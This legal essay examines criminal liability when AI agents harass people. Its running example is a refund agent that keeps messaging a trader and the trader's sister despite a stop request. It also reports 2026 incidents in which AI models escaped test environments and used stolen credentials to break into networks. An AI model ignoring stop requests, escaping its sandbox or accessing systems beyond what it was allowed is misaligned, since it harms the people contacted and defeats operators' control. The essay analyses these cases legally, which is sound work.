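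A record of the operator's instructions could be especially useful when the operator worked alone. In Tobin's case, the government's main witnesses were two of the other participants, Charles McGee and Allen Raymond. Raymond testified that large calling campaigns sometimes jam telephone lines by accident, and that he had told Tobin it could therefore be done on purpose. A list of calls might look the same whether the jamming was accidental or deliberate, so prosecutors needed someone who knew the plan. An operator who uses an agent may have no human accomplice who could testify, but the agent's log may contain the operator's exact words. The log could also clear an operator who told the agent to be polite and stop if asked.

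Logs may also establish what the operator knew. In version A, they would show that the stop request arrived on day two, with no sign that the operator looked at the messages until day five. In version B, they might show that the operator opened the request and left the agent running, which would prove knowledge but not necessarily purpose. In version C, the company's own log contains the complaints. However, the defendants discussed here were all individuals, and deciding what a company knew or intended is a separate problem. It also arises in *Kosar*, a private prosecution of a bank.

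Operators might try to avoid creating this evidence by never looking. Carlson's false sender addresses had a similar effect, because replies asking for the emails to stop went to someone else. In version A, the trader's request doesn't reach the operator either, but only because the operator has left the agent in charge of the inbox, which is an ordinary reason to use an agent. An operator who told the agent to hide complaints would be in a worse position, because that instruction suggests the operator expected some. The judges in Tobin's first appeal noted that wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge.

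## Whose conduct it is when an agent sends the messages

Harassment offences punish a person who pursues a course of conduct. In the refund example, the operator wrote one instruction and the agent wrote 64 messages. The prosecutor has to show that the messages were the operator's conduct before a court considers what the operator intended or knew. A wish to see the trader suffer would not be enough. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* illustrates this with homicide, where a person who wishes for or intends a death is not liable without an act.

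### The agent as a tool

The simplest approach treats the agent as a tool. Abbott and Sarch (2019) observe in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* that when someone hits another person with a rock, the thrower, not the rock, commits battery. The judges in *Hardy* and *Lennon* treated automatic calls and emails in much the same way. In *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, the law professor Gabriel Hallevy sees no real difference between a screwdriver, car or telephone and a robot that people use as a mere tool. *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide for lawyers, concludes that a user who commits a crime with the help of generative AI is in essentially the same legal position as any other offender.

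This approach appeals to prosecutors because it adds no mental element. If the messages are the operator's conduct, the prosecutor has to prove only the state of mind that the statute requires, which in England can be as little as "ought to know".

AI agents fit the comparison less well than telephones do, because they choose their own steps. Gless, Silverman and Weigend point out that a robot may have instructions to be independent and try new strategies. Its makers and users can then be certain only that it "will devise its own solutions". Melissaris (2023) goes further, arguing that programmers and owners have given up control over how such machines process data and what results. On this view, the machine's "decisions" affect the outcome so much that it appears impermissible to hold the programmer criminally responsible.

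That argument is too broad for the refund example. The refund operator chose the trader, set the goal and handed over three accounts, whereas a programmer may know nothing about any particular use of the software. The agent sent the messages in pursuit of the operator's goal. MJ Rathbun's operator could make the argument more convincingly, because publishing an attack on a maintainer is very different from fixing bugs.

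### The innocent agent

If software makes too many choices to count as a simple tool, a prosecutor can turn to the doctrine of innocent agency. Under this doctrine, an adult who uses a five-year-old to deliver illegal drugs is generally guilty of the delivery, because the adult arranged it and the child lacks the capacity to commit a crime. US federal law has a similar general rule in 18 U.S.C. 2(b), which punishes as a principal offender anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if they did it themselves. *Operational Agency* calls AI the "quintessential" innocent agent, since it can carry out complicated acts but cannot have a guilty mind.

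The federal wording suits software because it requires only that an act "be done". The Model Penal Code's version covers someone who causes an innocent "person" to act, and an AI agent is not a person. In a state that copied the Code, a prosecutor might therefore do better to call the agent a tool.

Either approach works in a case like Florence's. It doesn't matter that his chatbots had no guilty mind, because he had one and had set them up to give strangers his victim's home address.

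The innocent-agent doctrine does not apply when nobody has a guilty mind. According to Abbott and Sarch, the person behind the innocent agent must intend, or at least know, that it will cause the prohibited result. They imagine a "Harvard Automated Shopper" that buys class materials for new students. It unforeseeably learns from online discussions of engineering projects to buy radioactive material on the dark web, and has it sent to student housing, where students die. The programmers and the university had lawful aims and took reasonable care. None of them intended or foresaw the deaths, so none used the software as an innocent agent.

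Version A of the refund example has the same structure, although the harm is much smaller. In version B the operator learns that the messages are unwelcome only on day two, after starting the agent, so the charge would depend largely on the operator's failure to stop it.

An agent's independence therefore helps its operator in two ways. It makes the comparison with a tool less convincing, and it makes the prosecutor more likely to rely on a doctrine that, according to Abbott and Sarch, requires intent or knowledge even if a less culpable mental state is enough for the offence itself.

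### Why the operator is not an accomplice

An accomplice helps or encourages someone else to commit a crime. Under *Rosemond v. United States*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision that Just Security cites, an accomplice must take an affirmative step to further the offence and intend to facilitate it. There must also be a principal offender who commits the crime, and an AI agent cannot be one because it is not a legal person. The operator in the refund example therefore cannot be the agent's accomplice. A conspiracy charge fails for a similar reason, since conspiracy requires an agreement to break the law and typing an instruction into software is not an agreement with anyone.

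Accomplice liability becomes possible if a human user is guilty. For example, if an operator tells an agent to frighten the trader, the operator is the principal offender, and a prosecutor could ask whether the agent's developer intentionally helped.

Just Security compares two American prosecutions to show how difficult that would be. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited advertisements to hide that they were for prostitution and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. Several of its executives pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. They were not charged as accomplices, but the offence required a similar intent. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

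A developer that sells a general-purpose agent is in a position like FedEx's, even if it knows some customers will misuse the product. A developer that taught customers how to keep messaging people who had blocked them would be closer to Backpage. The US Justice Department has shown little interest in pursuing the first kind of developer. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of its criminal division, said in a speech about digital assets that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime".

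### Hallevy's three models

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposes three models for offences that involve AI. Hallevy's later paper, *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles*, restates the models and presents all three as workable within current definitions of criminal law.

- **Perpetration through another:** a person uses the AI to commit an offence and is liable as if they had committed it personally. This is the innocent-agent doctrine applied to software.
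- **Natural and probable consequence:** a programmer or user is liable for an offence that they did not plan but that was a foreseeable result of what they did.
- **Direct liability:** the AI itself is guilty if it meets every requirement of the offence, including the mental element.

The second model is the one that might reach the operator in version A. According to a passage that Abbott and Sarch quote, it covers a programmer or user who was negligent but had no criminal intent. It also covers one who deliberately used the AI to commit one offence, if the AI committed a different one.

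There is a reasonable case for this model. The person who starts an agent is often the only one who can set limits on it, and without a rule like this, people could reduce their liability by giving their agents more freedom. Criminal law already holds some offenders responsible for more than they planned. Under the felony murder rule, a burglar can be guilty of murder if he breaks into a house that seems empty and startles the owner, who dies of a heart attack. Abbott and Sarch would extend this reasoning to hackers who use an AI to steal money and unexpectedly shut down an electrical grid. They suggest a new offence of "Causing Harm Through Criminal Uses of AI".

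But the burglar and the hackers had already chosen to commit a crime, whereas the refund operator only asked for money back. Abbott and Sarch call Hallevy's label "odd" for this reason. The traditional rule applies to someone who intentionally helps with one crime, such as a theft, when the thief then commits another that was reasonably foreseeable, but a careless operator has not helped with any crime.

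The objection is most serious for offences that require a purpose to harass. Convicting a negligent operator of such an offence would punish them for something they did not intend and remove the intent requirement the legislature wrote. If the offence requires only negligence, the prosecutor can charge it directly and doesn't need the model. Liability is easier to defend in Hallevy's second situation. If an operator tells an agent to break into the trader's email account and the agent then bombards the trader with messages, the operator at least set out to commit a crime.

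### Punishing the AI itself

Hallevy's third model would make the agent the defendant. According to Abbott and Sarch, Hallevy sees no substantive legal difference between criminal liability for corporations and criminal liability for AI. They take the idea seriously but eventually reject it.

Random Darknet Shopper was an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized the program along with its purchases. They later returned everything except the Ecstasy. People had supplied the money and exhibited the goods, so a prosecutor could have found a human defendant.

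Abbott and Sarch expect this to be true of almost all harmful conduct by AI. They use the term "Hard AI Crime" for the remainder, where an AI does something that would be criminal for a person and no identifiable person is culpable. It may be impractical to trace the conduct to individuals, perhaps because thousands of people contributed to the software, or several people may each have been careless in ways too trivial to punish. Abbott and Sarch set aside cases in which a culpable person exists but the police cannot find them, since that problem is not specific to AI. If MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator ordered the attack, the incident is one of those cases.

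Their analogy with corporations is meant to answer the objection that a machine cannot deserve punishment. A corporation has no mind either, but it can face charges when its defective procedures cause serious harm, including when nobody can reduce the failure to one employee's wrongdoing. They consider three ways to satisfy or avoid the requirement of a guilty mind:

- A court could treat the state of mind of the AI's developer, owner or user as the AI's own, much as courts attribute an employee's state of mind to a company. This does not help with Hard AI Crime, because no human has a guilty mind to attribute.
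- Legislators could create strict liability offences for AI, although they would first have to treat software as capable of a voluntary act.
- A court could examine how the system processes information. An expert might testify, for example, that the refund agent registered the stop request but gave it too little weight.

Abbott and Sarch conclude that there is a coherent case for punishing AI and that convictions might deter developers and express public condemnation. But to be a defendant, an AI would need some form of legal personality, and they worry that rights would follow, as they did for corporations, which began with limited legal capacities and have since won constitutional protection for political spending. Software that nobody can switch off would also be hard to punish.

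They prefer to give each AI a "Responsible Person" with legal duties to supervise it, and to punish that person for breaching those duties negligently or recklessly. By default, this would be the manufacturer or supplier of a commercial product. For other software, it would be the owner, or the developer if there was no owner, or the user if nobody could identify a developer. If the refund agent came from a company, the duties would fall on that company, not the operator. If it ran on free software such as OpenClaw, they would probably fall on whoever owned that copy of the agent.

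They rejected punishing AI mainly because it could be costly and would require radical legal changes, when less disruptive measures offer much the same benefits. They added that Hard AI Crime did not seem common, but they wrote in 2019, before people could give an agent an inbox and leave it unsupervised for a week. Even so, punishing the refund agent would achieve little, since the operator could start another copy the same day.

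### Assigning intention without legal status

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), argue that the law can assign intention to an AI system's behaviour without making the system a legal person. They distinguish an entity's legal status from attribution, which determines who is responsible for its behaviour. Courts already attribute intent to corporations, and contract law binds people to agreements that their software made without human review. A court could similarly treat an agent's behaviour as intentional for a particular legal purpose and place the consequences on a human or a company. They reject Hallevy's model of direct liability for AI because an AI cannot be deterred or shamed, and any money it paid would come from its developer or operator.

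They support this with two experiments on AI agents. In 50 trials, they made an agent's working environment fail repeatedly. The agents almost never just retried a failed command. Instead, they switched to another approach, and some gave up, but none drifted from the original goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over software licences, agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that weren't in their instructions. An agent chasing a refund might similarly invent a deadline.

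Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's behaviour as intentional. The refund agent clearly meets two of them.

| Factor | The refund agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | Strong: the agent chose the wording, the channels and the sister |
| Goal persistence | Strong: it continued for five days, despite a stop request |
| Inducement of reliance | Weak: the trader never came to trust or depend on it |
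| Opacity | Mixed: the messages survive, but nobody may be able to explain why it ignored the stop request |
| Deployment context | Arguable: Gervais and Nay list finance as a high-risk area, but this was a small dispute with a business |

These factors would help a prosecutor less than they seem to. They show that the agent persistently pursued $180. If a court attributed that intention to the operator, it would be attributing an intention to recover money, which the operator already admits, and not a purpose to distress the trader. Attribution could matter more under a statute like Colorado's, which requires only deliberate contact, because the agent's later messages were deliberate in this functional sense.

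Gervais and Nay accept, however, that a system's behaviour might count as intentional in a civil case but not in a criminal one. For crimes, they use an agent's persistence mainly as evidence of what its operator or developer knew about the risk.

*Operational Agency* also keeps responsibility with humans, but it looks for their fault in the agent's design and records. It builds on the innocent-agent doctrine and on corporate cases in which courts combined what several employees knew. An agent's goal serves as evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of care. In the refund example, the goal was innocent, but the agent may have recorded that the trader was upset, and it evidently had no working rule for stop requests. If the developer knew that the safeguards would fail under ordinary use, the paper would hold the developer,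 not a naive user, primarily responsible. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the behaviour, and weak safeguards did not contribute to it, the paper would find no fault.

This is a sensible way to organise evidence, but it cannot replace the mental element in a harassment statute. The paper treats a developer as knowing about risks its own system flagged. That may be enough for negligence, but an unread log warning does not show that anyone wanted the trader to suffer.

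### Whether the message to the sister breaks the chain

An operator may accept responsibility for the messages to the trader but not for the one to the trader's sister. The operator never mentioned her and may not have known she existed. The legal question is whether the agent's choice was an intervening event, one that breaks the causal connection between a person's act and its result.

Criminal liability often depends on whether the harm was a reasonably foreseeable type of consequence. In an example from Abbott and Sarch, two expert programmers separately write code for a self-driving car, and their contributions interact so that the car deliberately hits people in striped shirts. This harm would fail the test because neither programmer could reasonably have expected it.

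Contacting a relative is much less surprising. Human debt collectors do it when a debtor stops answering, and an agent with an open-ended goal and the means to search for people may well do the same. Gless and colleagues observe that users can be certain only that a machine will find its own solutions. This seems to help the operator, but it also helps the prosecutor, because an operator who knows that an agent will look for new solutions cannot easily call a new solution an outside event.

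Whether the result was predictable depends largely on how a court describes it. An operator could have predicted that the agent would contact someone close to the trader, though nobody could have predicted a message to this particular sister on a particular day. The broader description is more appropriate because the test concerns the type of consequence. The agent's choice would then be part of how the tool was expected to work.

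The operator would have a stronger argument if they had told the agent to write only to the trader and had blocked it from contacting anyone else. The argument would be stronger still if a stranger had hidden an instruction in an email that made the agent write to the sister, because the stranger's deliberate act could well break the chain of causation.

There is little direct authority on whether messages sent by an AI agent are its operator's conduct. Gervais and Nay write that courts are less inclined to treat AI as an intervening cause, but they are discussing the performance of contracts. A criminal court may be more cautious because a conviction carries blame. Even an unbroken chain of causation shows only that the operator caused the contact, and the prosecutor still has to prove the mental element.

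### One instruction and 64 messages

Most harassment offences require at least two acts or occasions. A defence lawyer could argue that an operator who sent one instruction acted only once, and so did not engage in a course of conduct, however many messages the agent sent. The Model Penal Code defines an act as a bodily movement, and the operator's relevant movements ended when they sent the instruction.

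*Lennon* gives this argument some support, because the judge treated starting the email program as a single act. That helped the prosecution, since computer misuse did not require repetition, but in a harassment case the same reasoning would help the defence.

*Hardy* supports the opposite view, since the High Court held that 95 automatic calls could be harassment. But it does not settle the question, because Hardy had acted at least twice even without counting the automatic calls. He made the first call himself and then set the telephone to redial.

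The better view is that a court should count the contacts, not the operator's movements. Suppose a man pays a florist once to send his former partner a funeral wreath every Monday. Few people would say he had upset her only once. Defining an act as a bodily movement ensures that a crime begins with something a person did, but it leaves open how many communications that movement can produce. English law requires conduct on at least two "occasions", a word that fits separate deliveries or messages well. The federal telephone statute avoids the problem by covering anyone who "causes" a telephone to ring repeatedly.

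Counting the agent's internal steps would be no better. *Operational Agency* notes that an act can be spread over thousands of small computational decisions and become visible only when someone views them together. The trader receives the messages but never sees those decisions.

Counting contacts has a drawback in version A, where it turns one lawful request into a course of conduct by someone who never chose to repeat anything. The mental element already deals with the concern a court might raise, that a person does not "pursue" a course of conduct they know nothing about. Counting only the operator's own acts would produce a stranger result in version C. A company that configured its software once and ran it for 10,000 customers would have acted only once, however many messages each target received.

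## Whether recklessness can fill the gap

An operator who suspects that their agent may be pestering somebody, and leaves it running anyway, is reckless even if they have no wish to upset anyone. Whether this is a crime depends on whether recklessness is enough for the offence, whether the US Constitution requires more than the statute does, and whether a prosecutor can prove what the operator was aware of.

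### Whether the statute accepts recklessness

Recklessness is not enough for an offence that requires "intent to harass", such as federal stalking, even if the operator admits thinking "it may be driving them mad".

Other statutes specify no mental element for some part of the offence, and section 2.02(3) of the Model Penal Code then makes recklessness the default. Suppose a state made it a crime "to send repeated messages that cause another person serious distress" without specifying a mental element. Read literally, the statute would cover a sender who had no idea that the messages were distressing. Under section 2.02(3), the prosecutor would have to prove that the sender was at least reckless about both the repetition and the distress.

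The default often does not apply to harassment statutes, because most of them name a mental element somewhere. Under section 2.02(4), if a statute names a mental element once without saying which part of the offence it belongs to, that element applies to every material part unless the legislature plainly meant otherwise. A crime of "purposely pursuing a course of conduct that distresses another person" would therefore require a purpose to distress. Also, not every state has adopted these sections of the Code. Australia's offence of using a carriage service to harass is a rare harassment law in which a default rule supplies recklessness.

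English law has another offence for which recklessness is enough, but only if the target becomes ill. In *R v Burstow* (1997), a man harassed a woman over several months with silent telephone calls, visits to her home and workplace, and a menacing note, and she developed a severe depressive illness. The House of Lords held that he could be guilty of inflicting grievous bodily harm even though he had never touched her. The prosecution need only prove that the defendant foresaw a risk of some harm. Distress alone does not count as bodily harm, so the offence would apply in the refund example only if the trader developed a recognised psychiatric illness.

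### What the First Amendment adds

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, can require proof of a mental state that a statute leaves out. In the leading case, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages over two years to Coles Whalen, a musician who never replied. Some messages were mundane, some suggested that he was watching her, and one told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Colorado convicted him of stalking without having to prove that he understood how threatening his messages were.

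In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court set aside the ruling that had upheld Counterman's conviction. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that the First Amendment does not protect true threats, meaning serious statements that the speaker intends to commit unlawful violence. But she reasoned that if people could go to prison for threats they did not know they were making, they might also hold back lawful speech. The state must therefore prove at least recklessness, which here means that the speaker knew others could take the words as a threat of violence and sent them anyway. Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought an objective test protected speakers well enough, because a reasonable listener who knows the context can recognise a joke or an exaggeration.

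*Counterman* would help an operator whose agent composed a threat. Suppose the refund agent had written "we know where your sister lives" and the operator had never seen the message. The operator could not have been aware that those words might frighten anyone, so a charge based on them would fail in the United States unless the operator had foreseen that the agent might threaten people.

The refund agent makes no threats, so a second case, *Crawford*, is more relevant to it. Hart had to decide whether prosecutors must also prove recklessness when they rely on the amount of contact rather than the content of the messages. David Crawford's four-year relationship with a woman ended in 2018. For more than four years afterwards, he phoned, emailed and texted her, contacted her friends and family, sent gifts to her workplace and came to her house uninvited. She and the police repeatedly told him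 to stop. The police arrested him after catching him looking through her windows.

Crawford had made no true threats, and the prosecutors promised not to rely on the content of his messages. The trial court nevertheless ruled that *Counterman* required them to prove that he had recklessly disregarded the risk of causing serious emotional distress. The state supreme court reversed. Hart reasoned that *Counterman* limits punishment for what people say, whereas this charge rested on "the fact of, not the content of" the contact. Prosecutors could still show jurors the messages to prove the contact, so long as nobody asked them to convict because of what the messages said. Hart added that if using a defendant's words as evidence always raised a First Amendment issue, prosecutors could hardly use such words to prove any crime.

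Courts in two other states had already taken this view, and Hart quotes both. In *State v. Labbe* (2024), Maine's highest court held that *Counterman* does not govern every stalking case that involves speech or electronic messages. In *Corrigan v. State* (2024), an unpublished decision that carries less weight as precedent, the Minnesota Court of Appeals held that *Counterman* does not apply to convictions based on conduct rather than expressive speech.

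Another Colorado case is closer to the refund example because the defendant was partly asking for something back. In *People v. Morris* (Lipinsky, 2025), Daniel Morris's former partner told him to leave her alone and blocked his number. He called from someone else's phone, banged on the door of her studio and shouted questions such as "Can I get my passcode back?" The trial judge treated the questions as protected speech and withdrew the part of the charge that concerned contact, and the jury acquitted Morris of the rest. The Colorado Court of Appeals disapproved the ruling because the charge did not depend on what Morris had said.

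These decisions matter for an AI agent that repeats itself politely. Under *Crawford*, prosecutors can rely on the number of messages the refund agent sent, which was 64, rather than on their wording. The wording alone would give them little support, since a courteous request for money is ordinary protected speech whatever the operator was thinking.

The best argument against *Crawford* is that content and frequency are hard to separate. The test in Colorado's statute is whether the contact would seriously distress a reasonable person, which often depends on the messages' content. Sixty-four texts in five days from a hospital about a sick child would be welcome, while the same number from a former partner might be terrifying. Jurors who disregard the content cannot easily tell these cases apart, and if they consider it, they are judging speech. Lipinsky, who reached the same result as Hart,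 called drawing a bright line between speech and conduct "a perilous task".

The trial court in *Crawford* also reasoned that even if the charge did not depend on the content of the speech, it still restricted speech and so had to pass intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a restriction advances a substantial government interest. The court thought this test supported a recklessness requirement. Hart replied that the statute, as applied to Crawford, did not regulate expressive conduct at all. That is easier to accept when a defendant peers through windows than when a defendant only sends emails.

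*Crawford* still seems right about private messages. The trader has no duty to keep listening, though the operator remains free to ask for the refund. The agent's public comments are different, because other people may want to read them and those who don't can ignore them. A prosecutor would be wise to leave out the comments and rely only on the emails and texts. The US Supreme Court has not decided the point, so courts in other states may disagree.

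*Crawford* does not remove every mental element from the Colorado offence. In *Morris*, the jury still had to decide whether the defendant had "knowingly" approached the victim. Knowledge was easy to prove against a man who had banged on the door himself, but it may be the main dispute when an AI agent makes the contact. An operator who only suspects that an agent is sending a stream of messages is reckless about the contact but does not know of it.

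### What the operator has to be aware of

To commit an offence of recklessly harassing someone, the operator must have noticed a risk that the agent is harassing or will harass a person.

For recklessness, it is enough that the operator realised that this agent, with this goal and these accounts, might well bombard the person it was contacting. General knowledge that AI agents sometimes misbehave is not enough. Nearly everyone who uses them knows that, just as drivers know that cars kill people, and driving to work is still not reckless. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the operator knew the agent was pestering the trader, since that would be knowledge rather than recklessness. The operator also need not have foreseen the exact number of messages or the one to the sister.

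A warning on a set-up screen would be weak evidence that a user was aware of the risk, since many people click through warnings without reading them. Previous trouble with the agent would be better evidence. Chris Boyd's agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages, so he could hardly deny being aware of the risk if he gave the same agent access to his messages again.

The risk must also be substantial and unjustifiable. Even a moderate risk of harassing someone is hard to justify here, because running the agent without a message limit had only a tiny benefit. Using software to recover $180 is reasonable, and the operator would point to the time it saved, but the same agent could have done the job with a limit of three messages, which would have taken a minute to set.

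The Code's requirement of a gross departure from law-abiding behaviour may still protect the operator. If most people leave their agents unattended without a message limit, jurors who do the same are unlikely to consider that a gross departure. That could change as agents become more familiar and incidents more widely known, so the same behaviour could count as reckless in a few years even if it does not now.

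The operator in version A is not reckless, because it never occurred to them that the agent might pester anyone. Under an earlier English test, set out in the criminal damage case *R v Caldwell* (1981), a person who gave no thought to an obvious risk could count as reckless. The House of Lords abandoned that test in *R v G* (2003), a case in which two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. The judges thought it unfair to convict the boys of a serious crime merely because an adult would have noticed the danger. The change also protects an adult who starts an AI agent without thinking about what it might do.

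### What a stop request changes

In version B, the operator becomes aware of the risk when they read the stop request on day two. From then on, they also have less justification for taking that risk, because the trader has already received the claim.

Stalking statutes in states such as New York and North Dakota give a specific legal effect to a request to stop. Elsewhere, such a request is mainly used to prove what the defendant knew.

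The target does not have to put a request to stop into words. Whalen never answered Counterman but blocked him, and he created new accounts. A person who does this themselves knows they are getting around a refusal. An AI agent might treat a blocked address as a technical fault and try another, and its operator might learn of the block only by reading the log.

In version A, the trader's request reaches the agent but not the operator. Recklessness depends on what a person was actually aware of, and the operator does not become aware of an email just because their software opens it. The trader has taken the step anyone would expect, but it has no effect on the operator's criminal liability. If the trader could find the operator's home address, a letter sent there would be much better evidence of awareness.

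Putting the agent in charge of the inbox also removes the usual way people find out that they are upsetting someone. A prosecutor could argue that this made starting the agent riskier. But the operator would have been reckless when they started the agent only if they realised then that complaints might arrive and that nobody would see them.

### Failing to switch the agent off

Version B also has a timing problem. The operator suspected nothing when they started the agent on day one, and they took no action on day two, when they became reckless. Criminal law generally requires the conduct and the mental element to coincide, so recklessness that begins after the act is too late.

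English judges have found two ways around this problem. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968), a motorist parking on a constable's instructions drove onto the constable's foot, possibly by accident. When the constable told him to get off, he turned off the engine and left the car there for a while. A majority of the judges held that driving onto the foot and staying there were a single continuing act, so it was enough that he formed the intention partway through.

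In *R v Miller* (1983), the House of Lords based criminal liability on a failure to act. Miller was squatting in a house and fell asleep with a lit cigarette. He woke to find his mattress smouldering, moved to the next room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. Lord Diplock held that a person who accidentally creates a danger, and then becomes aware of it, is responsible for taking whatever steps they can to counteract it. Miller was guilty of arson because he had recklessly left the mattress to burn.

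Either approach could apply to an AI agent, but *Fagan* fits better. The agent in version B is still following the operator's instruction and using the operator's accounts when the stop request arrives, so leaving it on resembles leaving the car on the foot. The prosecutor could then disregard everything the agent did before the operator read the request. If the agent worked at a steady pace, it sent about 38 of its 64 messages in the last three days, far more than the two occasions that English harassment law requires.

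A court would have to extend *Miller*, which concerned damage to property. English judges have applied its principle to physical injury. In *DPP v Santana-Bermudez* (2003), a man falsely told a police officer that he had no needles on him, and she pricked her finger when she searched his pockets. The court held that this could be an assault. It is uncertain whether the principle extends to distress. One argument for extending it is that the duty would be light, because halting an agent takes a few seconds and puts nobody in danger.

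American law is less settled, but some courts recognise a duty to deal with a danger one has created. In *Commonwealth v. Levesque* (2002), a couple living in an empty Massachusetts warehouse accidentally knocked over a candle and left without reporting the fire, and six firefighters died. The state's highest court allowed a prosecution for manslaughter. A judge might hesitate to apply the same duty to unwanted emails because the harm is less serious.

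Neither approach makes an operator guilty of what happened before they found out. If the operator in version A halts the agent as soon as they see the messages on day five, they have not acted recklessly. If they leave it running for another two days, they are in the same position as the operator in version B. MJ Rathbun's operator also left the agent running, but the agent made no further attack, so this added nothing to a course of conduct.

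### The network intrusions of 2026

In autumn 2026, American lawyers and politicians argued over a similar problem involving agents that had broken into computer networks. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) describes an intrusion that OpenAI revealed in July. One of its AI systems had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, to get information it needed for a task. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed intrusions by their own models. The companies described the intrusions as unintended results of testing.

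Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports about OpenAI. Ohm said the result would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession. The conduct would plainly be criminal if a person had done it, so the whole dispute is about the mental element.

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has the same weakness as Colorado's stalking statute when an agent acts on its own. One of its offences requires only recklessness about the damage, but the defendant must first have accessed the computer intentionally. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove that defendants knew, at the time, the facts that made their access unauthorised. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law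 Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. A company did not intend access it knew nothing about, however carelessly it set up its test.

Former government lawyers disagreed about whether to prosecute. Michael Zweiback, once a senior cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. Kiran Raj, a former senior official in the department, thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company. Leonard Bailey, former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that the Act as it stands was not the right basis for a charge. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models to commit crimes, which would exclude all four companies on their own accounts.

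Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued that only the first company could plead ignorance. After a second, third or fourth intrusion, Kajunju told Johnson, the industry knows what its agents can do, so the next intrusion is at least "knowing". But this argument proves only recklessness, a lower standard. A company that has read about several escapes knows that its own agent might escape too. When it starts the next test, though, it does not know that the agent will enter a particular network without permission. Similarly, a company that has seen its agents bombard people is reckless if it carries on without precautions, but it does not know that they will bombard the next person.

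IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used the word "reckless" in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for both the test and the company's reported failure to take mitigating measures once it had discovered the incident. The first criticism is like blaming the refund operator for starting the agent, and the second is like blaming them for leaving it on after the stop request. If the reports about OpenAI's response are accurate, the second would be easier to prove, because by then the company knew of an actual intrusion and not just a risk.

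California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair and unlawful business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents, alleging deception and recklessness*). Because the lawsuit is civil, it cannot settle the criminal question, but a company with that many known incidents would find it very hard to deny knowing of the risk.

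An individual who uses an agent to recover $180 is less culpable than an AI company in several respects. The company employs specialists who look for this kind of behaviour, whereas the individual may have installed the agent a week ago. Sending a first reminder about a refund is not wrong, unlike breaking into a network for the first time. If prosecutors consider the companies too difficult to charge, they are unlikely to start with the individual.

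### A new offence of reckless deployment

Hawley proposed new legislation to fill the gap in hacking law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a plan to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that by 1 October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill that would impose criminal and civil liability.

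The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its standard is close to negligence. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

Accounts of the test for operators differ. Under the plan that Roll Call describes, recklessly deploying an agent would be enough. In 葉's account, the operator must know that the agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss. That would be much harder to prove and would raise the question of how software can be reckless. A prosecutor would much prefer the first version, because only the human's recklessness would have to be proved.

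The bill covers hacking, so it would not help the trader. A similar law for harassment might punish anyone who runs an AI agent while aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will harass someone, if it then does. In places that now require a purpose to harass, courts could then convict the operator in version B, but the operator in version A would still be not guilty.

One objection is that the offence would criminalise too much. Hawley's examples of harm from hacking were a crashed hospital emergency room and a bank forced to shut down, and most unwanted messages are far less serious. The Model Penal Code's general offence of recklessly endangering another person applies only to a danger of death or serious bodily injury. It would be odd to punish someone for risking annoyance when the Code does not punish them for risking a minor injury. The offence could also discourage useful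 activity, such as a tenants' group using an agent to write to landlords about repairs, if people feared prosecution over a few excess messages. A requirement of serious distress would meet much of this objection, but prosecutors would still have wide discretion over what counts as an unjustifiable risk.

Another objection is that the offence would catch too few people, because it would favour operators who avoid learning about the risk. A conscientious operator who reads about the dangers of agents becomes aware of the risk and so can be reckless. An operator who reads nothing and checks nothing is less likely to be prosecuted, even though their ignorance does not protect the people their agent contacts.

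The doctrine of wilful blindness deals with part of this problem. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that draws on criminal law, the US Supreme Court held that defendants are wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. That test would cover an operator who has the agent hide complaints, but not one who simply goes away for five days.

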